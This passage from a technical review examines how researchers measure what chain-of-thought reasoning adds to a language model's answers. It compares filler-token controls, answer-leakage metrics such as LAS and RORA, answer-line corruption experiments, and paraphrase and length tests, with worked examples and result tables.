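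Two further checks suggest that filler does help Opus 4.5. Repeating "pause" after the question raised its multiplication accuracy by 8.9 points, while repeating it before the question raised accuracy by only 1.6. Removing the prompt's sentence about filler made no difference, so the model wasn't simply following an instruction to use it.

### The best filler changes with the model, task and prompt

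Counting was the most helpful filler for Opus 4.5 but didn't help Qwen3-235B when the prompt contained ten examples. Random tokens helped Opus 4.5 with arithmetic but not with multiplication. Every kind of filler helped Qwen3-235B with counting variables, but none helped it with arithmetic.

The number of solved examples in the prompt also affected accuracy. Digits of pi and random numbers lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication without examples but raised it with ten. The kinds of filler that did the most harm without examples generally gave the best results with five or ten. At one filler length, only 4 of the 17 kinds helped without examples, but all 17 helped with ten examples, by an average of 2.1 points. The examples may show the model that the filler belongs there and that a short answer follows.

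Filler can also stop a model from answering in the expected form. Baherwani and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-397B on their own hardware, where it solved 90.6% of the multiplication problems with ten examples and no filler. Digits of pi raised accuracy by 1.2 points and dots raised it by 1.4, but names of animals or fruits lowered it to zero. With those names, the model wrote very long replies instead of short answers, though it could still multiply. An experimenter who used animal names as the only control would wrongly conclude that all the model's accuracy depended on the content of its reasoning.

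This kind of failure is harder to notice with teacher forcing, because the experimenter supplies the answer and sees only its low probability, not the long reply. The experimenter can catch the failure by sampling some replies after the filler or checking how much probability the model assigns to valid answers.

In *Score × Decoder*, Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026) also found a difference between kinds of filler. They asked two versions of Qwen3-1.7B to judge whether solutions to competition mathematics problems were correct, with no filler, dots or a countdown before the verdict, and ranked 100 solutions per problem by the probability of the verdict "correct". For the base version, which had no training to follow instructions, the average rank correlation between this probability and correctness was 0.355 without filler, 0.352 to 0.356 with dots, and 0.362 to 0.366 with a countdown. The countdown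 also made the top-ranked solution correct more often, while dots helped only slightly. For the instruction-trained version, neither filler had a clear advantage.

The difference in correlation is only about 0.01, and the prompt may explain part of it. The prompt included the instruction to reason silently "as the countdown progresses" even when the filler was dots, so the instruction fit only the countdown. Length is an unlikely explanation, even though a countdown from 50 takes more tokens than 50 dots, because countdowns from 10 to 80 gave similar correlations. The experiment measured the model's judgement of a finished solution, so the result may not apply to filler used when solving a problem.

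These results suggest there is no single neutral filler. In the pen example, suppose 75 has a probability of 0.30 after dots, 0.45 after counting and 0.01 after animal names. The gain over filler is then 1.18, 0.78 or 4.58 nats for the same reasoning. Reporting the full range across several kinds of filler is safer than choosing one. If a single figure is necessary, the most helpful filler gives the most cautious estimate of what the content adds. The experimenter should choose that filler on separate questions, because the best of 17 noisy results will be partly due to chance.

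The prompt should also contain examples with filler, to show the model the format. The other conditions need the same number of examples, with reasoning or nothing in place of the filler. Otherwise, the comparison would mix the effect of the filler with the effect of the examples.

### A benefit need not come from work on the question

Baherwani and colleagues found that counting helped Qwen3-235B at multiplication about as much when they blocked attention from the filler to everything before it, including the question. Without examples in the prompt, counting raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%, and to 60.7% with attention blocked. The log-probability of the correct answer rose by 0.63 without the block and 0.64 with it. This is evidence against the usual explanation for gains from filler, that the model computes something about the question at the filler positions.

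The blocked positions had no access to the question, so they can't have computed anything specific to it. The position that produced the answer could still use both the question and the filler. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may have changed how attention was distributed, or helped by moving the answer further from the question. In either case, the gain from filler can include effects other than extra computation on the problem. Subtracting the gain may still remove an unwanted effect from the score, but it would be wrong to attribute the whole gain to computation.

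The same experiments show that answer likelihood can rise even when the added text has no relevant content. With ten examples, digits of pi raised the average log-probability of the correct answer by 0.33, while accuracy went from 70.3% to 69.8%. A researcher looking only at likelihood would have seen a clear benefit, even though the model did not answer more questions correctly.

On the variable-counting task, filler made of animal names helped Qwen3-235B much more than Fibonacci numbers did. To find out why, the researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another to see which ones affect the result. They copied the activations at the filler positions from a run with animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers. Copying at any tested layer up to layer 30 recovered more than 90% of the accuracy difference. Copying at layer 60 recovered 40%,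 and copying from layer 70 onwards made the result slightly worse. Copying the activations at only one position had no useful effect.

The high recovery in the earliest layers is less informative than it seems, because activations there mostly reflect which token the model has just read. Copying them is close to replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animal names. The drop in later layers is more informative, since it suggests that the relevant information has already moved from the filler to the answer position by then.

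In a second test, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct answer from the average activation across the filler. At layer 75, its accuracy was 70.0% with animal names, 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers and 56.0% without filler, compared with 20% by chance. The activations over animal names contained more information about the answer than those over Fibonacci numbers, but a probe can't establish that the model used it.

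### Decoding what the model computes over filler

Brauer and colleagues found stronger evidence of question-specific computation in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They used four kinds of question with known intermediate results. For example, a model might have to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, or find the last letter of the capital of an Indian state. The prompt contained five examples with filler. These are the accuracies without filler and with one of the more helpful fillers and lengths:

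| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall one fact and add a number | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Recall two facts and add them | 21% → 24% | 27% → 35% |
| Recall a name and find a letter | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally on the first task, while scrambled numbers or letters did about 10 points worse. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts, filler turned about 9% of its answers from wrong to right, but the net gain was small, so filler must also have turned a good number from right to wrong.

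Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the models were computing. This method converts an activation inside the network into the words or numbers it most resembles. On questions with two facts, the first fact appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both facts usually still appeared but the sum did not.

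Brauer and colleagues also used the equations to compare filler directly with written reasoning. With dots, the intermediate values appeared across the layers in the same order as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. This fits the theory that filler gives a model more positions to use in one pass through its layers, but not the repeated passes that written steps allow. They caution that the comparison is visual and covers one task.

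The logit lens only shows that a value is present, so they also tested whether the answer depended on it. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. At 100 dots, they copied the model's key-value cache, the stored data that later positions read through attention, from the first question to the second. Before the copy, the first question's answer ranked 96th among the model's predictions for the second question. Afterwards it ranked 11th, and in 13% of cases the model gave that answer outright. The dots were identical in both questions, so the effect must have come from what the model had computed over them.

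This doesn't contradict the result for Qwen3-235B, where filler helped without access to the question. The models, tasks and prompts were different, and filler can help in more than one way. An experimenter who wants to attribute a gain to computation therefore has to test that explanation in the same setting where the gain occurred. Both tests require access to the model's activations, so outside researchers can't run them on closed models such as Claude and Gemini.

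Even when a model uses filler text for extra computation, the control doesn't show that it does the same computation while producing ordinary reasoning. If the reasoning contains equations, the model may simply use the equations.

### Fluent text as a control

Dots match the number of tokens in the reasoning, but not its style. If the reader becomes more confident after any text that sounds like reasoning, that effect will count as content in a comparison with dots. Separating the effect of style from the effect of content requires a control made of fluent text.

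One option is filler that sounds like reasoning but contains none. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) includes passages of this kind, with statements about going step by step, checking the work and having the answer, but no facts about the problem. Such text contains no number for the model to copy. But unlike dots, a phrase like "I know the answer to this" may itself encourage the model to answer with confidence.

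Filler can also consist of true statements about something else. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) inserts sentences of fixed length, such as one about the Earth taking 365 days to orbit the Sun, at the beginning or end of a reasoning chain. A second version changes 365 to 100, which makes the sentence false but barely changes its form. The study concerns models that judge answers, but the design would also work here. A difference in results between the two versions would show that the model reading the chain responds to whether the irrelevant text is true.

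Reasoning about another problem, such as the date calculation, matches the original most closely, but its conclusion can mislead the reader.

With invented probabilities, the pen question shows how the choice affects the score:

| Text in place of the equations | Probability of 75 | Gain over this text (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty dots | 0.30 | 1.18 |
| Phrases that only sound like reasoning | 0.35 | 1.03 |
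| A calculation of dates | 0.06 | 2.79 |

The first two rows differ by 0.15 nats, which is how much the style of reasoning adds beyond the extra tokens. The last row is the earlier example, where the score is high partly because the control misleads the reader. Baherwani and colleagues didn't try natural reasoning as filler, but list it as an extension of their experiments.

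## When the reasoning states the answer

Most chains of thought state the answer, but filler of the same length doesn't. The reader can copy that answer whether the steps before it are sound, wrong or missing, so the answer-likelihood gain can't distinguish copying from using the steps.

### Three forms of leakage

The pen calculation, "7 × 12 = 84. 84 − 9 = 75. The answer is 75", contains the answer twice, once as the result of the last calculation and once in the answer line. Deleting the answer line still leaves the answer in the calculation.

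Wording can also let a reader guess an answer that the text never states. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about what marathon runners might be prone to if they push themselves too hard. The options are passing out, death and exhaustion, and the explanation is "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". A search for "exhaustion" would find nothing, even though "exhausted" reveals the choice.

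The pen question shows how much depends on what the experimenter deletes:

| Text given to the reader | Probability of 75 | Gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Both equations and the answer line | 0.98 | 1.59 |
| The answer line alone | 0.97 | 1.58 |
| Both equations, no answer line | 0.98 | 1.59 |
| "7 × 12 = 84. 84 − 9 =" | 0.70 | 1.25 |

The answer line alone gets almost the full score, but deleting it from the complete text doesn't change the score, because the reader can still copy 75 from the last equation.

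### Scoring leaking explanations separately

Hase and colleagues studied explanations that a model writes for its own answers. They scored an explanation by how much it helps an observer, called the simulator, to predict the model's answer, even if that answer is wrong. Their leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) works as follows:

1. Train a simulator to predict the model's answers from the question and the explanation. During training, leave out one or the other at random, so that the simulator can later work with either alone.
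2. For each example, let s(q,e) be 1 if the simulator predicts the model's answer from the question and explanation together, and 0 if it doesn't. Define s(q) and s(e) in the same way for the question alone and the explanation alone.
3. Call an explanation leaking if s(e) = 1 and non-leaking if s(e) = 0.
4. Average s(q,e) − s(q) over the leaking explanations to get LAS₁, and over the non-leaking ones to get LAS₀.
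5. Compute LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁)/2.

The simulator was T5-Base, a small language model. Hase and colleagues counted its correct predictions instead of using its probabilities, which didn't reliably match how often it was right.

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. The leaking explanations raise the simulator's accuracy from 60% to 100%, and the other ten raise it from 40% to 50%. The plain average improvement is 0.37, but LAS weights the two groups equally, so it is (0.10 + 0.40)/2 = 0.25.

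The non-leaking group is often tiny. By the simulator's test, about 85% of human explanations leaked in a set of everyday-knowledge questions, and about 97% in a set of sentence pairs, so about 3% of the explanations in the second set determine half the score. Hase and colleagues want to know what an explanation contributes beyond revealing the answer. They don't consider leakage a fault in itself, since people normally mention the answer when they explain it.

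Explanations written to support a given answer scored higher on LAS than explanations written from the question alone, and one method came close to the human level. Training a model to write explanations that help the simulator, with a penalty for trivial ones, raised LAS in some settings.

Equal weighting limits the influence of copying but doesn't remove it. An explanation that only restates the answer gets full credit in the leaking group whenever the simulator couldn't predict the answer from the question alone. Jiang and colleagues found this on ECQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions also used to test REV, where bare statements of the answer had a higher LAS (0.506) than human explanations (0.365). If every explanation leaks, as would be common in mathematical reasoning, LAS₀ has no examples and LAS is undefined.

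The leakage test can also penalise complete explanations. "7 boxes of 12 is 84, and 9 were sold" doesn't include the answer, 75, but a capable simulator can work it out without seeing the question. LAS would therefore group this text with "The answer is 75". A stronger simulator would move more explanations into that group, so the score depends on the simulator's ability as well as on the text.

### Training a reader to ignore the leak

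Jiang and colleagues' own method, RORA, tries to measure only the information that remains after removing the leak. In the notation of V-information, the target is I_V(R∖R_L → Y | X), where X is the question, Y the answer, R the explanation and R_L its leaking part. Since leaking and useful words are hard to separate in ordinary sentences, RORA trains the reader to disregard the leak:

1. Train a small, simple model to predict the answer from the explanation alone. Estimate how much each token contributes to its predictions, average this over the dataset, and flag tokens above a threshold. A small model is useful here because it can't learn to reason and has to rely on shortcuts such as a restated answer.
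2. Blank out the flagged passages and have a language model fill them in to suit each possible answer. An explanation that ends "The answer is True" gets a counterpart that ends "The answer is False". The correct answer attached to both versions stays the same.
3. Train a reader Φ on all the versions, with a penalty that pushes it to use only features that work equally well in every version.
4. Train a baseline reader Θ on the questions without explanations, and compute the average of log p_Φ(y|x,r) − log p_Θ(y|x) on the original explanations.

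The training loss in step 3 is

L(Φ) = Σₑ [Lₑ(Φ) + λ‖∇_w Lₑ(w·Φ)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Here Lₑ is the prediction loss on version e of the dataset, and w rescales the reader's output. If rescaling could lower the loss on one version, the gradient is nonzero and the reader is penalized. A reader that copies the answer line does well on the originals and badly on the altered versions, so training discourages copying.

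Jiang and colleagues tested RORA on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need several facts. They compared human explanations with three artificial kinds, and also ran their method without its leakage controls:

| Explanation | RORA | Without leakage controls | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.115 | 0.121 | 0.024 |
| Human, plus an answer line | 0.119 | 0.673 | undefined |
| Question and answer merged into a statement | 0.043 | 0.505 | 0.131 |
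| Answer line alone | 0.038 | 0.673 | undefined |

Without the controls, adding an answer line multiplies the score by more than five, to 0.673. This is close to ln 2 = 0.693, the score for moving the reader from a coin toss to certainty, so the reader was probably just copying the answer. With RORA, the answer line makes almost no difference. Results on ECQA were similar, with 1.30 for human explanations, 1.33 with an answer line added and 0.025 for the answer line alone.

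RORA's scores also correlated more strongly with human ratings than REV's did (0.36 versus 0.05) when annotators rated explanations by four language models for 229 questions. RORA ranked the four models in the same order as the annotators did, but so did the version without leakage controls. The artificial explanations are therefore better evidence that the controls work.

The method needs several trained models for each dataset, and its scores depend on the settings. When λ was too low, explanations with an answer line scored higher than the same explanations without one. When λ was above about 100, the reader discarded useful features too, and scores fell towards zero.

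Applying RORA to open-ended mathematics would be harder. Jiang and colleagues tested it only on yes/no and multiple-choice questions, which have few possible answers. The pen question has no short list of answers to write counterfactuals for, and averaging over a dataset might not flag 75, because that number gives away the answer to this question but to few others.

### What happens when only the answer line changes

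*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) examines how lines that state the answer distort a common test of reasoning. The experimenter corrupts part of a chain, gives the chain to a model and measures the loss of accuracy. The part whose corruption causes the largest loss supposedly matters most.

Garcia divided worked solutions to the school mathematics problems in GSM8K into thirds. The corruption swapped operators such as plus and minus, raised numbers by one and exchanged phrases such as "plus" and "minus". These are the accuracies of Qwen 2.5-3B:

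| Corrupted part | With answer line | Without answer line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96.0% |
| First third | 98% | 94.3% |
| Middle third | 97% | 89.7% |
| Final third | 21% | 92.0% |

When the reasoning includes the answer line, only its final third seems to matter, and corrupting that third cuts accuracy by 0.76. Removing the answer line reduces this drop to 0.04, and the middle third then matters slightly more than the final third. Most of the final third's apparent importance therefore came from the answer line, which contains no reasoning.

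The reported p-value of 0.022 applies to the remaining loss of 0.04, not to the fall from 0.76. Garcia also describes both losses as coming from the same 300 problems, but the accuracies behind 0.76 appear only for a set of 100. The difference between the two losses is much too large for this discrepancy to change the conclusion.

A further experiment set the answer line against the steps. Garcia kept the correct steps and changed only the last line to a wrong answer:

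| Model | Gave the wrong answer from the line | Gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 63% | 28% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 98% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73% | 27% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48% | 52% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 30% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 1% | 94% |

The 100% for Qwen 2.5-7B includes answers with the right digits but a stray minus sign, and counting only exact matches gives 30%. The wording of the test also varied between models. With the wording Garcia used for the 32B model, the rate was 59% for Qwen 2.5-7B, 6% for the 14B model in the same family and 1% for the 32B model. Larger models in this family followed a wrong answer line less often, but Qwen3-14B still followed it in almost half of cases, so size isn't the only factor.

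A model that resists a wrong answer line may still be influenced by a correct one. When the line and the steps agree, as they usually do, the line may make even a model that checks the steps more confident.

Garcia also combined correct and corrupted steps with correct and wrong answer lines:

| Steps | Answer line | Accuracy, Qwen 2.5-3B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
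| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 98.7% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

The steps have a considerable effect on accuracy, but it is hard to see when the answer line is correct. If that line is wrong, correct steps raise the 3B model's accuracy from 2% to 40%. Garcia concludes that the answer text matters far more than the steps, which is true when the answer line is correct, since wrong steps then lower accuracy by at most five points.

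In one control, Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer in 59% of cases when it came at the end of the chain, but in only 2% when it came in a header before the question. In another, a neutral sentence at the end never produced the wrong answer, so the copying depended on the last line's content as well as its position. In 69% of cases, Qwen 2.5-3B also followed a wrong answer line placed after its own correct steps. The base version of Qwen 2.5-7B did so in 90%, so instruction training is an unlikely cause of the copying.

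The sentence that replaces the answer line can itself introduce errors. Qwen 2.5-7B put a wrong minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers after one of Garcia's substitutes, "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Researchers should therefore try several substitutes and inspect the replies.

### Garcia's three prerequisites

Garcia proposes three requirements for any study that corrupts reasoning to find out which parts matter:

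- **Question-only control.** The model must be significantly more accurate with the chain than with only the question, in a test that compares the two on the same questions.
- **Description of the format.** The experimenter must report where the chains state the final answer, and warn readers if it is always in the same place.
- **Sweep over all positions.** The experimenter must corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report every result.

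The question-only control guards against the ceiling problem, in which the model can answer without the chain. Let acc be accuracy with the chain and acc₀ accuracy with only the question. Garcia's "question-solvability confound" is present in a set of questions if

acc − acc₀ ≤ ε

for some small ε. The definition applies to a whole set, but Garcia also filtered individual questions when building a set of 60 artificial problems. A question stayed in only if accuracy without the chain was below 50% over three runs.

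The chains for those 60 problems set out important quantities early and have no answer line. Corrupting the first third cut Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the final third left it at 70%. On GSM8K, the same model lost accuracy only when the final third was corrupted. Testing a single format, or only the end of each chain, would have led to the wrong general conclusion.

The main findings apply to chains with an explicit answer line and to open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Garcia didn't test larger or closed models, where the effect may be weaker. For Qwen 2.5-32B, chains without an answer line gave 100% accuracy, and corrupting any third of a chain lowered accuracy by at most two points. Garcia measured accuracy, so the results don't show how many nats an answer line adds to a likelihood score.

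### Does the final result belong to the reasoning?

One could object that a result is part of the reasoning that produced it. Someone who works out 84 − 9 on paper writes down 75 to avoid calculating it again, and it is sensible to copy that number later. Removing 75 from the reasoning removes the result of a completed subtraction as well as the stated answer.

Garcia's own data support this objection. When Garcia interrupted Qwen 2.5-3B while it was writing and asked for an answer, accuracy was 2% after one step, 14% after two and 56% after the complete chain. Fewer than 4% of the answers it eventually got right were available after the first step. The model needed the steps to reach the answer, even though it could later copy the answer from the finished text.

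In the pen example, removing both mentions of 75 lowers the gain from 1.59 to 1.25 nats. The missing 0.34 nats include the benefits of copying the answer and of not having to subtract 9 from 84, and the score doesn't show how much each contributes. The problem is worse for a question with only one step. If the shop has 7 boxes of 12 pens and sells none, the whole solution is "7 × 12 = 84". Without 84, the text only repeats the question, so the gain would be close to zero even though the calculation produced the answer.

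An experimenter who wants to know whether writing helped the model reach its answer can reasonably keep the stated result in the reasoning, since the writing produced it. Testing whether the visible steps support the answer requires removing the result. Reporting the gain both with and without the result shows how much the gain depends on this choice.

### Masking and truncation

A simple way to remove the result is to mask it with a neutral symbol. Masking every 75 turns the pen calculation into "7 × 12 = 84. 84 − 9 = #. The answer is #". This keeps the useful 84, but it misses "seventy-five" and any wording that hints at the answer. It can also remove too much, because if the question said that each pen costs 75 cents, the mask would hide the price as well.

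Masking every number is more thorough, because it also hides results that the experimenter failed to match to the answer. But it also removes the 84 that made the problem easier, leaving only the order of the operations: "# × # = #. # − # = #. The answer is #". If the probability of 75 then falls to 0.22, the gain is 0.10 nats. The other 1.49 nats can't all be attributed to copying, because some may have come from the 84.

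Masking a word can leave grammatical clues to what it was. In "She # ride horses", the form "ride" suggests a hidden word like "can" or "doesn't", because the verb would otherwise be "rides". Jiang and colleagues found in pilot experiments that models can use such clues to detect a hidden negation, which may give away the answer to a yes/no question. They therefore filled the gaps with natural wording instead of masks.

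They also explain why training a reader on both masked and unmasked explanations isn't enough. The reader can learn to copy the answer when it is visible and use the other words when it isn't. This works well on both kinds of text, so the invariance penalty doesn't discourage it.

Truncation cuts the chain just before its first mention of the answer instead of masking the answer, which leaves "7 × 12 = 84. 84 − 9 =". It also removes every later step, including those that don't depend on the answer. If a chain begins "It's probably 75, but let me check", truncation removes the entire calculation. It can also cut too early when the same number appears for another reason, and it leaves in hints that come before the answer. Chains that were equally long may have very different lengths after the cut, so the adjustment for length has to come after it.

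### How early the answer appears

In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) report figures showing how much truncation could remove. They had Qwen3-8B solve the same 935 mathematics problems under two conditions. In one, it saw only the problem. In the other, it also saw the correct answer and an instruction to write reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only chains that ended in the correct answer.

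The median first mention of the answer came 59% of the way through the reasoning when the model hadn't seen the answer, and 30% of the way through when it had. Cutting the reasoning at that point would remove about two fifths of a typical chain written without the answer and more than two thirds of one written with it. In 13.3% of the chains written without the answer, the correct answer appeared within the first 5% of the text, so truncation would leave almost nothing.

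Lee and colleagues summarise this with the answer-first rate, the share of chains that mention the correct answer within the first 20% of the reasoning:

AFR = (1/N) Σ 1[pos(c) < 0.2]

where pos(c) is the position of the first mention in chain c, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and N is the number of chains. "75 pens are left, because 7 × 12 = 84 and 84 − 9 = 75" counts as answer-first, while the usual pen calculation doesn't. The rate was 26.6% when the model hadn't seen the answer and 47.4% when it had.

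They then trained copies of Qwen3-8B on each set of chains and tested them on 500 competition problems. The copy trained on chains written without the answer scored 95.1%, and the copy trained on chains written with the answer visible scored 78.9%. Within that second set, a copy trained on the 438 answer-first chains scored 64.2%, and one trained on the other 497 scored 86.2%. Deleting the line that first stated the answer, typically 1.4% of the text, raised the score for the answer-first chains to 88.8%.

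Part of the difference between early and late chains came from the problems. On the problems with answer-first chains, 48.9% of the chains the model wrote without seeing the answer also mentioned it early, compared with 6.0% on the other problems. Lee and colleagues therefore trained further copies on each group's chains written without the answer. These copies scored 94.0% and 94.8%, so the problems alone can't explain the large loss.

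The answer-first rate is useful for comparing sets of chains, but it is weak evidence about any single chain. A model may mention the answer early because it guessed correctly, because the problem was easy, or because the number occurs in the question. The experiment is also about chains as training data, and a chain that makes poor training data may still tell a reader a lot about the answer.

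## Paraphrase and verbosity tests

Even when the reasoning doesn't state the answer, the gain can depend on its wording as well as its content. A paraphrase test separates the two by rewording the reasoning without changing its content and recomputing the answer's probability. A verbosity test compares a longer and a shorter version in the same way.

Take the pen calculation, cut off before the final 75:

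| Text given to the reader | Probability of 75 | Gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| "7 × 12 = 84. 84 − 9 =" | 0.70 | 1.25 |
| "Seven boxes of 12 make 84 pens, and selling 9 leaves" | 0.68 | 1.22 |
| "Count the pens in the boxes, and taking away those sold leaves" | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The second text barely changes the probability, so the wording of the equations had little effect. The third text lowers it a lot, but only because the paraphrase left out the number 84.

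Such a drop has three possible causes: the new text lost content, the new text is unfamiliar to the reader, or the original wording carried information that the model used and a person would overlook. The third cause matters most for monitoring, but a drop is evidence for it only once the experimenter has ruled out the other two.

An unchanged probability is also easy to overinterpret, because a model whose answer doesn't depend on its reasoning will pass any paraphrase test. *Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026) found that paraphrasing Qwen's solutions to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, barely affected how well probability-based scores picked the best of several solutions. Cutting off the later steps also made little difference, so the scores were insensitive to much of the content as well as the wording.

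### Early results and a counterexample

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used paraphrase to test whether a chain's wording carries information. A language model reworded only the opening sentences of a chain, because the ending nearly always states the answer. This model was not shown the question, so nothing prompted it to improve the solution. The 175-billion-parameter model under test then continued from the reworded sentences and answered.

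Accuracy stayed almost the same on nearly all of the eight multiple-choice tasks, and Lanham and colleagues concluded that the phrasing was unlikely to explain the benefit of reasoning. However, on seven of the tasks, reasoning had either lowered accuracy or raised it by less than 5 percentage points, so there was little benefit for a paraphrase to remove. The model also wrote the rest of each chain in its own words, so it could have restored whatever the paraphrase removed. Probabilities give a more sensitive test than accuracy, and Liu and colleagues use them in a metric they call paraphrasability.

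von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found a case where paraphrase did harm. They took correct chains from nine open reasoning models, cut them at five points, had another model paraphrase the text up to the cut, and let the original model continue. The models usually still reached the right answer, but paraphrasing shortened their reasoning and lowered their accuracy. It also removed expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "let me check", which seem to help models catch mistakes.

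The researchers compared 100 paraphrases with the originals by hand to confirm that the meaning was the same. The paraphrases may still have lost content, depending on what counts as content. "Let me check" contains no fact about the problem, but it makes a check more likely to follow. A paraphrase can therefore keep every fact and calculation and still remove something useful, even if the original wording hid no information.

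### Longer examples in the prompt

*The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024), an influential early study of verbosity, changed the length of the worked examples in the prompt, not the reasoning about the question itself. GPT-4 expanded the examples with up to five kinds of step: explaining key words, repeating the question, summarising progress, checking the answer and writing an equation.

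With the longer examples, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 65.8% to 78.8% when the original examples were machine-written, and from 64.7% to 70.1% when people had written them. But on SingleEq, a set of one-equation problems, lengthening the human-written examples lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 89.0%. Compressing examples by merging sentences cut accuracy to roughly its level with no examples. Jin and colleagues concluded that the length of a chain matters more than its correctness.

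New examples, like requests for longer reasoning, change what the model writes. Wang and Reid object that the added steps may help for reasons other than length. For instance, a step that checks an answer adds reasoning as well as words. Nobody verified that the expanded examples had the same content as the originals.

The evidence from incorrect examples is weaker still. In the arithmetic example that Jin and colleagues print, the faulty line is "10 + 8 = 48", but the total is right and the next line correctly gives 10 + 38 = 48. A model could easily learn the right method from it. They also report results for the best number of steps on each dataset, which exaggerates the improvement if they chose that number using the test questions.

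### Why longer reasoning looks harmful

Simply comparing long and short chains often suggests the opposite, that longer chains reduce accuracy. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted solutions to MATH-500 into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% in the lower-middle groups and was only 44.4% in the longest group. The accuracy of QwQ and Qwen3 hardly varied with length.

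Wrong responses tend to be longer partly because hard problems draw longer attempts and more errors. Comparing attempts at the same problem removes that effect, but wrong responses can still be longer. *ShorterBetter* (2025) collected ten responses to each of 150 problems from two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On problems with both right and wrong responses, the wrong ones were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) also adjusted length within each question. Accuracy depended on length mainly for questions the model sometimes solved, and was highest near or slightly below the average length of a correct response.

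A model may write more because an attempt is going badly, or because it chose a harder method. Suppose it solves the pen problem 100 times, sometimes multiplying 7 by 12 and sometimes adding up the boxes one at a time:

| Method | Short chains correct | Long chains correct |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying | 36 of 40 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Adding box by box | 6 of 10 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Both together | 42 of 50 (84%) | 33 of 50 (66%) |

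Long chains do 18 points worse than short ones overall, but length makes no difference within either of the two methods. This is because most long chains use the more error-prone method. Comparing only chains that follow the same method, or plan, removes the false effect of length.

### Pairs that follow the same plan

Wang and Reid applied this idea to 25 models. They sampled many answers to each question and paired a shorter chain with a longer one that followed the same plan and had at least 1.5 times as many tokens. The model generated both chains, so neither contained rewritten text that might differ from its usual output.

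A language model, Qwen3-Next-80B, judged whether two chains shared a plan without seeing their numbers. On GSM8K, a program first checked that the chains performed the same operations in the same structure. MATH-500 solutions are often symbolic and don't suit that check, so the judge alone decided whether they matched. Wang and Reid therefore had a second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, reassess 6,065 MATH-500 pairs, including every pair in which only one chain was right, since only those pairs can make the two accuracies differ.

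The table gives the accuracy of the longer chains minus that of the shorter ones on MATH-500, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Models | Qwen judge | Claude judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distillations | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) | +3.2 (2.2 to 4.3) |
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| Models not trained to reason | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

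Extra length made almost no difference to the accuracy of the independently trained reasoning models. For one of them, Qwen3-4B, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252 before the pairing and about zero after it. Length helped the DeepSeek distillations slightly, but not similar models that other groups had trained from the same base and teacher. Wang and Reid therefore attribute the benefit to a quirk of those models.

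They also say that the results don't depend on the judge. That holds for the two groups of reasoning models, but for the models not trained to reason, the estimate goes from about zero to clearly negative when the judge changes. On GSM8K, by contrast, length helped some such models, improving Mistral-7B by 7.9 points.

Pairing chains by plan can miss a real benefit of long reasoning, which is the chance to try another method. If a model notices its mistake and succeeds with a different method, the longer chain no longer matches a short one that used only the original method. The comparison therefore shows that using more tokens on a given plan rarely helps, but it doesn't show that long reasoning is useless.

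### Checking helps, restating doesn't

Two chains can share a plan and still differ in content. After the pen calculation, one longer chain might add "Check: 75 + 9 = 84, and 84 ÷ 12 = 7", which tests the result, while another might add "So there were 84 pens at first, and the shop no longer has 9 of them", which only repeats part of the calculation.

Wang and Reid had a language model label what each longer chain added, using ten categories and without knowing which chain was right. They then compared pairs in which only the longer chain was right with pairs in which only the shorter one was. Elaboration and restatement were no more common in one group than in the other, for any family of models. Among the DeepSeek distillations, checking a result and testing it by substitution were both more common when only the longer chain was right. Checking was also linked to success in the independently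 trained reasoning models. A second labeller agreed, and two analyses based only on word counts gave similar results.

This supports the view that extra tokens help through their content. But the models may check more often on attempts that are already going well. Adding or deleting checks in otherwise identical chains would be a stronger test of cause and effect.

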